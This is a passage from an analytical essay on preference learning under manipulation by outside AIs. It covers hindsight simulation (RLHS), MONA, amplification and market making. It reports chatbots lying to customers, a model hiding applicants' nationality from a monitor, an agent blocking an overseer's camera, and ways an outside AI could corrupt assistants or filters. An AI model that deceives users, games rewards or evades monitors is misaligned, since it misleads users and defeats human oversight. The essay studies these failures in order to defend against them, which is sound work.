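An outside AI can exploit ambiguity by hiding something from every user. If no user ever suspects that an app sells their data, no rating will reveal how much they would mind. Hiding the sale from most users would be less effective, because a few ratings from people who had found out could show that it matters, provided the learner assumes that users have similar values.

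### How an outside AI gets past a belief model

In these examples the learner knew the user's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, as long as the correct beliefs would leave no ambiguity. In the jacket example, suppose the learner doesn't know whether the user thought the bright jacket was waterproof, and gives this a probability of $q$. Its estimate for the colour is then

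$$\hat{R}_{\text{bright}} = 5 - 4q.$$

It correctly prefers the plain waterproof jacket to the bright, leaky one if $4 > 5 - 4q$, or $q > 1/4$, so a rough idea of what the user believes would be enough.

But an outside AI, such as a seller's, has no reason to keep the errors small. It could convince the user of something the belief model doesn't include, for example that a local workshop made the bright jacket by hand. If the user adds 3 to the rating for this, a learner that models only beliefs about colour and waterproofing will attribute the extra 3 to the colour. More ratings won't reduce the error if the seller's AI makes the same claim about every bright jacket.

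Persuasion that changes the user's values causes a different problem. $R$ is fixed in both theories, so neither can represent a user whom a seller's AI has talked into loving bright colours. The user's beliefs about the jacket may all be true, leaving no false belief to correct.

The learner also needs to know the products' real features. If it reads the same false product page as the user, it too will think the bright jacket is waterproof. It will then infer the user's preferences correctly but still buy the wrong jacket. This is ordinary fraud, and a learner can guard against it by checking the facts, but a model of the user's beliefs doesn't help with that.

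Asking the user what they believe might be the simplest defence. People in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were very bad at noticing falsehoods, but they could answer "Do you think this jacket is waterproof?" without noticing any. The learner could compare the answer with a reliable source. It would still need a way to choose the right questions, and users wouldn't want to answer many about one jacket.

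To avoid writing down the features and beliefs by hand, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a very capable AI model in place of the list of features. The learner would fit weights that predict the user's ratings from the model's representation of what the user believed, then apply the same weights to its representation of what really happened. This works if the model's representations *cover* the user's, meaning they can express every combination of real values and ratings that the user's own features can.

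The hard part is representing what the user believed. Lang and Forré suggest showing the model only what the user saw, instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiments.

The first suggestion suits cases in which the user lacks information that nobody could infer from what the user saw. Persuasion is different because a capable model may recognize that a sales pitch is misleading even when the user believed it, and its representation would then omit the user's false belief. Telling the model to think like a typical evaluator might restore that belief, but the digital twin experiments described earlier suggest that the model would capture typical mistakes better than this user's. It would also become a human simulator, answering as a person with limited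 evidence would, which helps in representing the user's beliefs but harms its representation of the facts.

### Rating after the consequences

Collecting feedback after the user knows the outcome avoids having to model what they believed. Liang and colleagues, whose shopping chatbot learned to lie about 8K screens, also tested this remedy. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones could be unethical, so they simulated the consequences and then asked for feedback. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

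They compare two estimates of how well things will turn out for the user. Let $z^H$ be the user's state of mind after talking to the chatbot, $\theta^H$ the user's preferences, and $EU(s, z^H; \theta^H)$ the total benefit that the user can expect over the next $N$ steps if the world is in state $s$. The *foresight value* is the user's own estimate,

$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H(\cdot \mid z^H)}\big[EU(s, z^H; \theta^H)\big],$$

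where $b^H$ is what the user believes about the world. The *AI-expected hindsight value* replaces the user's beliefs with those of a world model, an AI model that predicts what will happen:

$$\overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\big[EU(s, z^H; \theta^H)\big].$$

Here $z^W$ is the world model's internal state and $P^W$ is its resulting estimate of the world. The chatbot can raise $\overrightarrow{V}$ by making the user more optimistic, but it can't raise $\overleftarrow{V}$ this way if developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

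For example, suppose a purchase is worth 1 if it meets the customer's requirement and -1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot has made the customer 90% sure that a television has an 8K screen, the foresight value is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If the world model correctly predicts that the television doesn't have one, the hindsight value is -1.

Each training example in the experiment took five steps:

1. A simulated customer with one absolute requirement asks a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see the full table of features.
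2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The world model reveals the outcome. With *partial hindsight*, the customer learns only limited information, such as whether the purchase meets the requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, they learn everything.
4. The customer compares the service with that of a second shop's chatbot and chooses the better one.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to behave like the one that the customer chose.

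The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the world model. The researchers scored the benefit to the customer as 0 for buying nothing, -1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The table gives the results for a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, trained by reinforcement learning. Satisfaction is also on a scale from -1 to 1.

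| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | -0.71 |
| After partial hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The last row is the most informative for preference learning. The chatbot's own model was a less accurate simulator, but it still turned a large loss into a small gain. Liang and colleagues argue that the inaccuracy does little damage because the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to cause them.

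A further experiment tested two versions of another small chatbot, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
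|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from -1 to 1 | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that asked customers only at the end of the conversation would not have learned that one chatbot was misleading them. The effect on real people's outcomes is the strongest evidence for any method in this area. But the participants chose from prewritten questions, received prewritten answers and spent no money of their own, and the researchers had told them what to want. The study therefore shows that hindsight feedback makes a chatbot more honest about a known requirement, but not that it uncovers what people want when nobody has told them what to want.

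In a separate check of ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the simulated customer's preferred shop matched the majority's every time, and its purchasing decisions matched 95% of the time. The match was much closer than in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, probably because a single explicit requirement leaves little room for people to differ.

Simulating later events has other uses too. CollabLLM, a system from 2025, scores a chatbot's reply by simulating the later turns of the conversation.

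### What hindsight doesn't show

The chatbot could still mislead customers about anything that partial hindsight left out. When one customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, the chatbot trained with hindsight said the only suitable model cost $950, though another cost $770. The customer bought the expensive one, which did have adjustable racks. By Liang and colleagues' measure, the purchase was worth about 0.81 instead of 1. The customer had no way to find out about the cheaper dishwasher, which oracle hindsight would have revealed.

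An outside AI could exploit such gaps on purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pair of headphones gives its user 0.9 in enjoyment but also sells recordings of their conversations, which they would count as a loss of 0.6 if they knew. A rival pair is worth 0.7. If the user finds out about the recordings with probability $n$, the average hindsight rating of the first pair is $0.9 - 0.6n$, which exceeds 0.7 whenever $n$ is below 1/3. The seller's AI can get the first pair rated higher by hiding the recordings, even if the learner waits for years. A simulation that told every simulated user about the recordings would give the first pair its true score of 0.3. Simulated hindsight can therefore be better than real hindsight, but only if somebody includes the hidden facts in the simulation.

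Those facts also have to come from a source that the outside AI can't alter. In Liang and colleagues' shop, the researchers generated a correct table of features for each product. A world model in a real shop would have to learn about products from sellers' descriptions and customers' reviews, and a seller's AI could change both. Keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt protects the model from the chatbot but not from false product pages.

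Persuasion after the purchase is harder to deal with. The purchasing assistant described earlier already waits 30 days before it counts the user's rating, and the seller's AI uses those 30 days to win the user over. A simulation that faithfully included the seller's messages would reproduce the inflated rating. Leaving the messages out would avoid this but also lose any useful information in them. Even with a more accurate world model, the designers have to decide which influences to include in the simulated future.

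Another way to beat hindsight is to delay the harm. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback after $N$ steps gets closer to ideal feedback as $N$ grows. If the largest and smallest possible rewards per step are $\bar{r}$ and $\underline{r}$, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, then stopping after $N$ steps can distort the comparison between two options by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1-\gamma}.$$

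How reassuring this bound is depends on $\gamma$. With one step per day, a 30-day hindsight horizon reduces the bound to about 4% of its original value if $\gamma = 0.9$, but only to 74% if $\gamma = 0.99$. In an ordinary shop, events after the horizon may be similar for every product and cancel out. But a seller's AI that knew the horizon could offer a generous first month and raise the price on day 32.

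### Rewarding foresight instead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that training advanced AI systems on outcomes is dangerous because the systems may learn to influence those outcomes in ways that nobody notices. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains a system on an overseer's advance judgment of whether each step is a good idea, rather than on how things turn out.

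Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows it:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

An AI system can therefore learn to take an early step whose only purpose is to corrupt a later evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*, and define it as an undesired strategy that earns a high reward through at least two steps, which are necessary together but not sufficient individually. MONA trains each action only on

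$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The system can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

Experiments on three tasks compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In the first task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so easy that bad code would pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate tests it never saw.

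In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its wording and hardly ever triggered the monitor. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to the decisions, which were about as good as they could be without that information.

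The third task is a small version of the SmartVault problem. An agent on a grid earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. An agent trained with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped.

The language-model tasks had only two steps and some odd features. In the programming task, Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. In one run of the loan task, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and it still hid the information. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so the monitor may not have caused the concealment. The experiments show that cutting the link to later rewards stops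 this kind of behaviour, but they don't show how well an overseer could guide a system through hundreds of steps.

A purchasing assistant that learns to favour sellers with persuasive AI systems is also engaged in multi-step reward hacking. The assistant first chooses the seller, and the seller's AI then raises the user's later rating. MONA would keep that rating out of the assistant's training, so the assistant would not be rewarded for the seller's persuasion.

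### What foresight costs

MONA prevents good surprises as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. They offer MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones, whose mistakes people can usually detect and correct.

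MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking in a single step. The chatbot that lied about 8K screens needed only one false statement to get a better rating, and an overseer who believed the statement would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent sycophancy for the same reason, and would combine it with other ways to help overseers spot bad actions. They advise developers to make each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately.

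Training can use a compromise between the two methods, in which each action gets credit for the next few steps. In the camera task, lengthening this horizon made the agent more capable but also more likely to block the camera. When the overseer's judgement was poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. But even when that judgement was very noisy, some horizons produced an agent that completed the task without blocking the camera.

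### Where the two proposals disagree

Responding to RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can reduce sycophancy but think it invites multi-step reward hacking. To show how, they replaced the overseer's advance judgement in the loan task with a simulated outcome. A fixed copy of the model made the final decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision was used as the summary's approval. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries whose tone revealed the applicant's nationality, and the fixed copy detected this. The hack returned even though training still ignored the model's own future rewards.

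This is a fair warning, but the loan task differs from the shop. Its rewards favoured discrimination that the designers had forbidden, so a system that learned from outcomes was likely to discover it. In the shop, the simulated outcome correctly showed whether the customer got what they had asked for. Hindsight helps only if evaluators can recognise a bad outcome after seeing it, just as foresight depends on their recognising a bad plan before trying it. People can often tell that a television lacks an 8K screen once it is in the living room, but they may never find out why a loan application failed.

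Using a forecaster to supply the foresight can also bring the problem back. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who asks a prediction market how useful an action will be. In the loan task, traders might spot the nationality hidden in a summary, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why its predicted reward was high. A learner's forecaster can cause the same problem. If it predicts the rating a user will give in 30 days, the prediction will reflect the effects of whatever a seller's AI does in the meantime. To get MONA's protection, the learner would have to rely on what the user would think of the purchase now.

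Training conditioned on the user's beliefs protects the learner only from influence after the judgement. A seller's AI that misleads the user before the purchase directly corrupts the user's foresight, and the user may then discover the truth only in hindsight. Planted evidence can mislead a forecaster of the user's present opinion as easily as a simulator of future events.

Training on advance approval has an unexpected advantage against threats. In the example of the software vendor whose AI slows down a user's files after each trial of a rival product, the assistant learns from the user's complaints to avoid the rival. An assistant trained only on advance approval would never see those complaints. It would keep trying the rival as long as the user thought that was a good idea, and the vendor would gain nothing by slowing the files. The user would have to put up with slow files in the meantime,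 and might withdraw their approval after working out the cause. But a user who recognises the threat can decide whether to give in, which an assistant that sees only bad outcomes can't do.

The choice between foresight and hindsight also depends on why people change their minds. Suppose users expect a product to be worth 0.50 but rate it at 0.95 a month later, and a safe alternative is worth 0.80. A fraction $g$ of such products are worth 0.95, and the rest are worth 0.50 but have ratings inflated by a seller's AI. A learner that relies on the later ratings gets an average of $0.50 + 0.45g$, so it does better than the safe alternative only if $g$ is above 2/3. Most pleasant surprises today may well be genuine. But the more learners rely on later ratings, the more sellers gain by inflating them, which will lower $g$.

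## Does recursive amplification reduce the exposure or spread it?

Foresight and hindsight feedback both fail when the user can't judge what they see, for example because a seller's claims are technical. *Amplification* gives the user, or whoever judges the learner's work, many AI assistants that answer smaller questions. The forecaster then predicts what this assisted judge would say. The assistants can catch false claims the user would have believed. But an outside AI can fool assistants too, and in the best-known version of amplification, each generation of assistants learns from the one before.

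### Amplification and distillation as a loop

Christiano set out that version in 2016 under the name ALBA. An assisted judge is slow and expensive, so ALBA alternates amplification with *distillation*, which trains a fast model to reproduce the judge's answers:

1. A person answers questions, and training produces a fast model, $A_0$, that answers as the person would.
2. The person takes on harder questions with the help of many copies of $A_0$. To decide which laptop suits a user, they might ask one copy how much each laptop weighs, another how often the user travels and another whether the reviews look genuine.
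3. Training produces a second fast model, $A_1$, that answers as the person and the assistants did together.
4. Copies of $A_1$ replace the old assistants, and the cycle repeats.

In symbols,

$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distil}(\text{Amplify}(A_n)).$$

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way. It searched through possible moves to find better ones than its neural network would have picked without searching, then trained the network to pick those moves directly. But the rules of Go determine who wins, so a bad habit eventually leads to lost games. ALBA has no comparable check, because its only standard is the assisted judge's opinion.

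When the forecast is about a user who has AI help, the assistants' answers, $h$, also shape what the user believes. Good answers make persuasion and doctored observations less effective, but the outside AI can now also manipulate the user through the assistants, $m \to h \to b \to j$.

Even modest help could be enough. In the purchasing example, the seller's AI succeeded with probability $q = 0.8$, and the purchasing assistant starts to choose the wrong product when $q$ exceeds two-thirds. Fact-checking assistants might catch the kind of falsehood that people missed in the persuasion trials. If they stopped slightly more than one attempt in six, $q$ would fall below two-thirds and the purchasing assistant would choose A.

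Amplification makes forecasting harder, though. Most records of past judgements come from people without a team of assistants, so the forecaster has to extrapolate to people who have one. It also has to predict what the assistants will write, and forecasts of AI-written text carry the risks described earlier.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that an outside AI has a 5% chance of corrupting any one sub-answer and that the judge needs 20 of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is corrupt is

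$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Christiano recognised that splitting up work multiplies the chances of failure, and proposed *reliability amplification* to counter it. Three copies of an assistant discuss a question and each proposes an answer. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If this works as well as a simple majority vote, a sub-answer is corrupt only when at least two of the three copies are:

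$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.0073.$$

The chance of at least one corrupt sub-answer among the 20 then falls to about 14%. But this assumes that the copies fail independently. If an argument that fools one copy fools all three, they all vote for the same wrong answer, and the chance stays at 64%.

| Copies answering each sub-question | Chance of at least one corrupt sub-answer in 20 |
|---|---|
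| One | 64% |
| Three, failing independently | 14% |
| Three, with a fifth of each copy's failures shared by all | 26% |
| Three, with every failure shared | 64% |

In the third case, adding more copies would never bring the figure below 18%, because voting does nothing about the shared failures.

A corrupt sub-answer doesn't always spoil the final answer. If only three of the 20 sub-answers could change the decision, the chance that at least one of those three is corrupt would be 14%, even without voting. But an outside AI that could identify those three would concentrate on them, and each one's chance of being corrupt would then probably exceed 5%.

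The starting error rate matters a great deal when the loop repeats. Suppose that any corrupt sub-answer spoils the final answer, and that distillation copies the resulting error rate exactly. Without voting, an initial rate of 0.1% grows to 2% after one round, 33% after two and almost 100% after three. With independent majority votes, the error rate shrinks only if it starts below about 1.7%. An initial rate of 1% falls to 0.6% and then 0.2%, while 5% rises to 14% and then 64%.

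Christiano describes the same race more generally. Suppose an amplification step adds $\Delta'$ to the system's capability and multiplies its error rate by $R'$, while a reliability step costs $\Delta$ in capability and divides the error rate by $R$. The system can improve in both respects if

$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

For example, suppose amplification adds three units of capability but makes errors 20 times as common, while each reliability step removes one unit and cuts the error rate to a seventh. About 1.5 reliability steps would then return the error rate to its original level, leaving a net gain of about 1.5 units. Christiano thought it plausible but far from certain that real systems would satisfy the condition.

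Voting among assistants is also harder than voting among calculators, because a question may have many acceptable answers. If 99 answers out of 100 are good, and the copies choose at random and can't recognise each other's good answers, the error rate stays at 1% however many copies vote. Questions about preferences often have many good answers. For example, several jackets might suit a user equally well.

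The copies also communicate before they vote. With a 5% error rate, there is a 14% chance that at least one of three copies is corrupt. If a corrupt copy were capable enough to always persuade the other two, consulting three copies would nearly triple the error rate. Christiano accepts that his scheme fails against such a powerful adversary and needs participants of roughly equal ability.

### Smaller questions leave less room for an attack

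Christiano's *universality and security amplification* addresses the failures that copies of the same agent share. He writes that if a clever argument can turn one copy of him against the group, showing it to ten copies will turn all ten. *Security amplification* therefore tries to make a group harder to attack than any of its members by ensuring that no member sees enough of the attack for it to work.

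In one example, an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a group of such agents splits up every message, one member sees only the word "solitaire", and another knows only that someone is said not to be doing something. The group can work out what the phrase means without any member reading all of it. An attacker would have to manipulate the group into putting the phrase back together, which is harder if the members randomise how they word their messages to each other.

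To describe this precisely, Christiano imagines asking somebody to think of questions at random. Half the time, the person invents a large question and takes one of the smaller questions that would come up in answering it. If $\mu(Q)$ is the probability of ending up with the question $Q$, its complexity is

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q).$$

A carefully engineered attack should be much more complex than a common question. Let $k^A$ be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, and $k^0$ the complexity of the basic questions that nobody can split further. If $k^0 < k^A$, the group can break a dangerous question into harmless ones. Repeating the process with groups made of groups should raise the complexity of the simplest successful attack.

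A sub-question is simpler than its parent if it could have come from many parents. "When did this happen?" might come up while investigating the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. If each question splits into $N$ parts, complexity falls as long as no possible parent accounts for more than $1/(2N)$ of the total probability of all possible parents. With 16 parts, each part has to leave out about five bits of information about the original question.

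People could test whether the basic questions are safe. One person checking a question every 30 seconds, full time, gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten people could check two million. Choosing suspicious questions should make the search 10 to 1,000 times as efficient, and Christiano concludes that testing the equivalent of 100 million random questions is feasible. He would feel fairly safe relying on $10^8$ questions containing no attack and unsafe relying on $10^{30}$, but doesn't know where between them attacks would start to appear. The safe end is quite restrictive, because picking one question out of $10^8$ takes no more information than an eight-digit number, which is much less than a customised sales pitch contains.

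However, somebody eventually has to decide whether an argument is convincing, and splitting up the words doesn't help with that. Christiano suggests that the group examine a description of its own reasoning, such as "we accepted this conclusion because of these two premises", and ask whether it should have been persuaded. An attack could survive if it were convincing in this review and in each further review of the group's reasoning. He isn't sure whether such an argument would count as an attack or just as a good argument.

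Splitting a task into small questions can also make preferences harder to predict. Christiano gives the example of translation, which gets worse if no translator may read a whole sentence. After enough rounds, the group may know only that it should consult a dictionary. Predicting whether someone will love a song or a coat probably depends on a similar overall impression, which the forecaster couldn't rebuild from questions about tempo or sleeve length. Christiano hopes that the group could still learn to use outside experts for such tasks, but an outside AI can corrupt their advice too.

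The group can also go wrong even when every member behaves well. Suppose one member answers "What does the user want?" and another works out which action best satisfies that answer. Each step looks harmless, but together they make the group pursue a fixed estimate of the user's wishes instead of staying open to correction. An outside AI can then misdirect the group by corrupting only the first answer.

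A commenter raised a more general problem with *meta-execution*, Christiano's main method for splitting up questions. It lets a group carry out any computation that a computer can, so a message could lead the group through a harmful program in steps that look harmless to each member. Christiano later added a note to his original post accepting that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible. In *Prize for probable problems*, which invited people to find flaws in his approach, he wrote that some important parts of thinking may be too big for it, and listed this as a possibly fatal obstacle.

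### What distillation preserves

Distillation can turn one successful attack into a lasting fault. Suppose a seller's AI sets up a review site that fools the assistants, and the assisted judge repeatedly concludes that the site is reliable. Distillation then trains the next fast model to reach the same conclusion. When a later judge asks whether the site is genuine, the assistants answering are copies of that model. Every later generation might inherit the mistake, even if the seller's AI stopped operating.

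The assistants are also least likely to fail independently after distillation, because they are copies of one neural network with the same weaknesses. Randomising their answers or giving them different context helps against fragile attacks, but not against an attack that works in most contexts. Voting can even make an attack more likely to succeed. If an attack fools each copy independently 60% of the time, it fools a majority of three copies 65% of the time.

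The method of distillation affects how much damage a rare failure does. A model that imitates a judge who gives a terrible answer 1% of the time will also give one about 1% of the time. Training a model to maximise the judge's average approval creates little incentive to copy these answers, because a 1% failure rate changes the reward of any action by only about 0.01 on a 0 to 1 scale. That protection disappears if the failures are concentrated on one type of question. For example, if the seller's AI fools the judge whenever somebody asks about its products, the reward for recommending them is always wrong.

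Security amplification removes only the weaknesses that come from the human judge. Christiano acknowledges that training introduces others, which developers would have to fix separately. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, is more pessimistic. It argues that most AI safety plans depend on helper models that train or check a main model, and expects these plans to fail because the main model will be able to exploit the helpers. It rates the main model's ability to exploit them as medium for most methods, including ordinary learning from human feedback, but high for the version of Christiano's loop that uses imitation.

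Those ratings are FAR AI's judgements and concern the system under training, not an outside AI. But an outside AI with access to the assistants' inputs could exploit the same weaknesses, and a seller's AI controls some of those inputs whenever the assistants read its product pages. Amplification is therefore most likely to reduce the exposure when the assistants check facts against several sources and are built from different models. If the assistants are all copies of one model that reads what the seller supplies, amplification is more likely to spread an error than to remove it.

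### Could an assistant recognise a long persuasion campaign?

Assistants could also protect the user by screening messages before the user reads them. Christiano described a future in which automated systems examine most of his messages and tell him what effect each is intended to have. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, raised the problem of a patient attacker. He imagined telling his own AI to talk to Christiano in Dai's name over a long period and convert him to some ideology without setting off the filters. Dai asked how a filter could distinguish this from two people discussing morality.

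Dai guessed that the filter would model what he might naturally say and flag anything unusual. But people change their minds, and an assistant might warn its own user that voicing an unexpected new opinion would make them look compromised and get them blocked. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted people would think. If the filters were wrong, fixing them might become impossible, because nobody could tell a sincere proposal to improve them from another attack.

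Christiano would instead have the filter predict a message's effect on its reader, without judging whether the sender is malicious. In his view, recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. If an attacker generates many messages and sends the one it predicts will manipulate the reader most effectively, an equally capable defender can make the same prediction. The defender could then correct a false claim or help the reader stick to their own policy on threats.

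He supported this with a simple model. Let $X$ be the judgement that the user would reach after ideal reflection, $X'$ the judgement they actually reach and $X''$ their assistant's best estimate of $X$. The assistant acts on $X''$. If it knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't expect a message to push $X''$ in a chosen direction:

$$\mathbb{E}[X''_{\text{after}} \mid \text{message}] = X''_{\text{before}}.$$

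A message that predictably changes $X'$ makes $X'$ weaker evidence about $X$, so the assistant gives $X'$ less weight. This defence resembles the condition described earlier that stops a learner from pushing its own conclusion in a chosen direction, but here it limits an outside AI. It depends heavily on the assistant knowing as much as the attacker. Christiano also noted that nobody has defined ideal reflection, and that other people's behaviour, which the attacker may know more about, is evidence too.

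Dai replied that the worst attacks would use false philosophical claims that neither the user nor the assistant could refute. Christiano agreed that such cases are harder. In his example, an attacker thinks of several things a person might naturally say and always sends the one that most favours its conclusion. Each message looks normal, but the errors accumulate. The defender can see that each message favours the conclusion and, after a few messages, that this happens suspiciously often.

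Suppose natural remarks push the user in either direction equally often, and an attacker always sends whichever of four remarks pushes furthest in the attacker's direction. The attacker gains about 1.03 standard deviations per message on average, or about 9.3 after nine messages, whereas chance alone would usually produce a total between -3 and 3. Only about one innocent correspondent in 1,000 would push that far by luck, so a filter could notice the campaign within ten messages, with an occasional false alarm.

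An honest friend with good reasons for a conclusion will keep pushing towards it, just as an attacker would. To tell them apart, the assistant would have to know whether the reasons are good, or see the remarks that the attacker chose not to send. Christiano thought this problem arises only when the right answer depends on something other people know but the user and assistant don't, or when the user wants to reach a conclusion together with others. For those cases, he suggested telling the assistant not to treat messages from untrusted people as evidence about what is good.

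Manipulation is much easier to guard against in shopping than in moral philosophy. An assistant can check whether a laptop weighs what the seller claims, and its user doesn't need the seller's help to decide what matters in a laptop. The assistant could pass on the seller's facts after checking them and ignore any change in the user's stated tastes that followed the seller's messages. It would sometimes ignore a real change of taste, but the user could overrule it. The larger difficulty is that Christiano assumes the defender is as capable as the attacker, and a large company may run a better model than its customers do.

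### Forecasting what a person will finally believe

Screening tries to keep bad arguments away from the user. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger, the first author of the work on conditioning, proposes exposing the forecaster to every argument that might change the user's mind. One model, the forecaster $M$, predicts what a person will finally believe. A second, which he compares to a trader in a market, tries to change that belief. For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows:

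1. The forecaster reads the question and any arguments so far, and predicts the probability, $p_t$, that the person will finally give to "yes".
2. The trader writes an argument that it expects to change the forecaster's next prediction as much as possible, in either direction.
3. The argument joins the transcript and the forecaster predicts again. This continues until the predictions stop changing or the models reach a limit on the number of rounds.
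4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, $p_H$.
5. Training rewards the forecaster for predictions close to $p_H$ and the trader for each change it caused.

Afterwards, developers discard the trader and use the forecaster to answer questions. The two losses, which training tries to make as small as possible, can be written as

$$L_M = -p_H \log p_t - (1-p_H)\log(1-p_t), \qquad L_{\text{trader}} = -|p_{t+1} - p_t|.$$

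For questions that need a longer answer, the forecaster predicts a probability for each possible text that the person might write.

The predictions should settle for the same reason a market price does. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the answer is "yes" costs $p$, and a trader can do something that changes the real probability to $p'$. If $p'$ is higher, the trader buys "yes" shares and expects to earn $(p'-p)/p$ per dollar. If it is lower, the trader buys "no" shares and expects to earn $(p-p')/(1-p)$. At a price of 0.60, a trader with an argument that raises the probability to 0.90 expects to earn 50 cents per dollar, and one with an argument that lowers it to 0.30 expects to earn 75. The price is stable only when no available action would move the probability, so a stable price reflects every manipulation that somebody could attempt.

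Hubinger applies this to beliefs. At the stable point, the forecaster predicts what the person would think after hearing every potentially convincing argument, without anyone having to present them all. A forecaster trained this way could give a preference learner some protection against persuasion. If a sales pitch for B works on users only until they hear the obvious reply, the stable forecast already accounts for both. A seller's AI that delivers the pitch to a real user may change what that user says, but the forecast of the user's final view should stay the same. This protection covers only arguments the trader could find, so a seller's AI could still move the forecast if it had a better argument or had falsified the facts available to everyone.

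The trader must also be *myopic*, meaning that it cares only about its current step. A trader that planned ahead could earn more by releasing its evidence in a misleading order. Moving a prediction straight from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.4, but moving it from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and then 0.9 earns 0.8. Hubinger proposes checking for such planning during training, and thinks it is easier to detect whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans. The person checking would get advice from the forecaster, which is one of the models being checked.

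### Letting the person consult the forecaster

Some questions need more arguments than anyone can read. In a reader's example, a person who can add only two numbers at a time must judge the sum of a long list. The person has no reason to trust the trader's claim about the sum of half the list, so the number of arguments needed grows with the list's length.

Hubinger's answer was to let the trader cite the forecaster's own predictions in its arguments. The trader can say that the forecaster predicts $x$ for the first half and $y$ for the second, so the total is $x + y$. The person only has to check one addition. If the forecaster is right about every list shorter than this one, $x$ and $y$ are correct, and a wrong prediction for the whole list gives the trader a winning argument. The forecaster is right about lists of one number, so by induction it learns to be right about all of them.

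This is amplification in another form, with the forecaster acting as the assistant, and it has the same weakness, since the person now relies on answers they can't check. The reader pointed out that the forecaster could support "8 − 5 = 2" with its prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and support that with its prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. Hubinger agreed that the person has to break each question into smaller ones, as in ordinary amplification. Otherwise, several sets of answers may be stable, and whatever selects among them strongly influences the result.

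Preferences usually lack the obvious order from small to large that lists have. A forecaster might predict that a user will like B because B suits their lifestyle, and that B suits their lifestyle because they will like it. An outside AI that instilled both predictions early in training could leave the forecaster with a stable but false account of the user.

Hubinger also proved that, with perfect training and a way to refer to parts of very large objects, the recursive version can correctly answer any yes-or-no question that a computer program could settle. Another reader objected that no physical machine could do what the proof requires, so safety arguments about the perfect version don't establish that a real one is safe. Hubinger agreed with the main point and said that developers would need guarantees for imperfect systems. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda,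 treats this as an open problem for this family of methods. The open questions are when these methods have good stable points and how researchers can limit their errors.

### When the better argument loses

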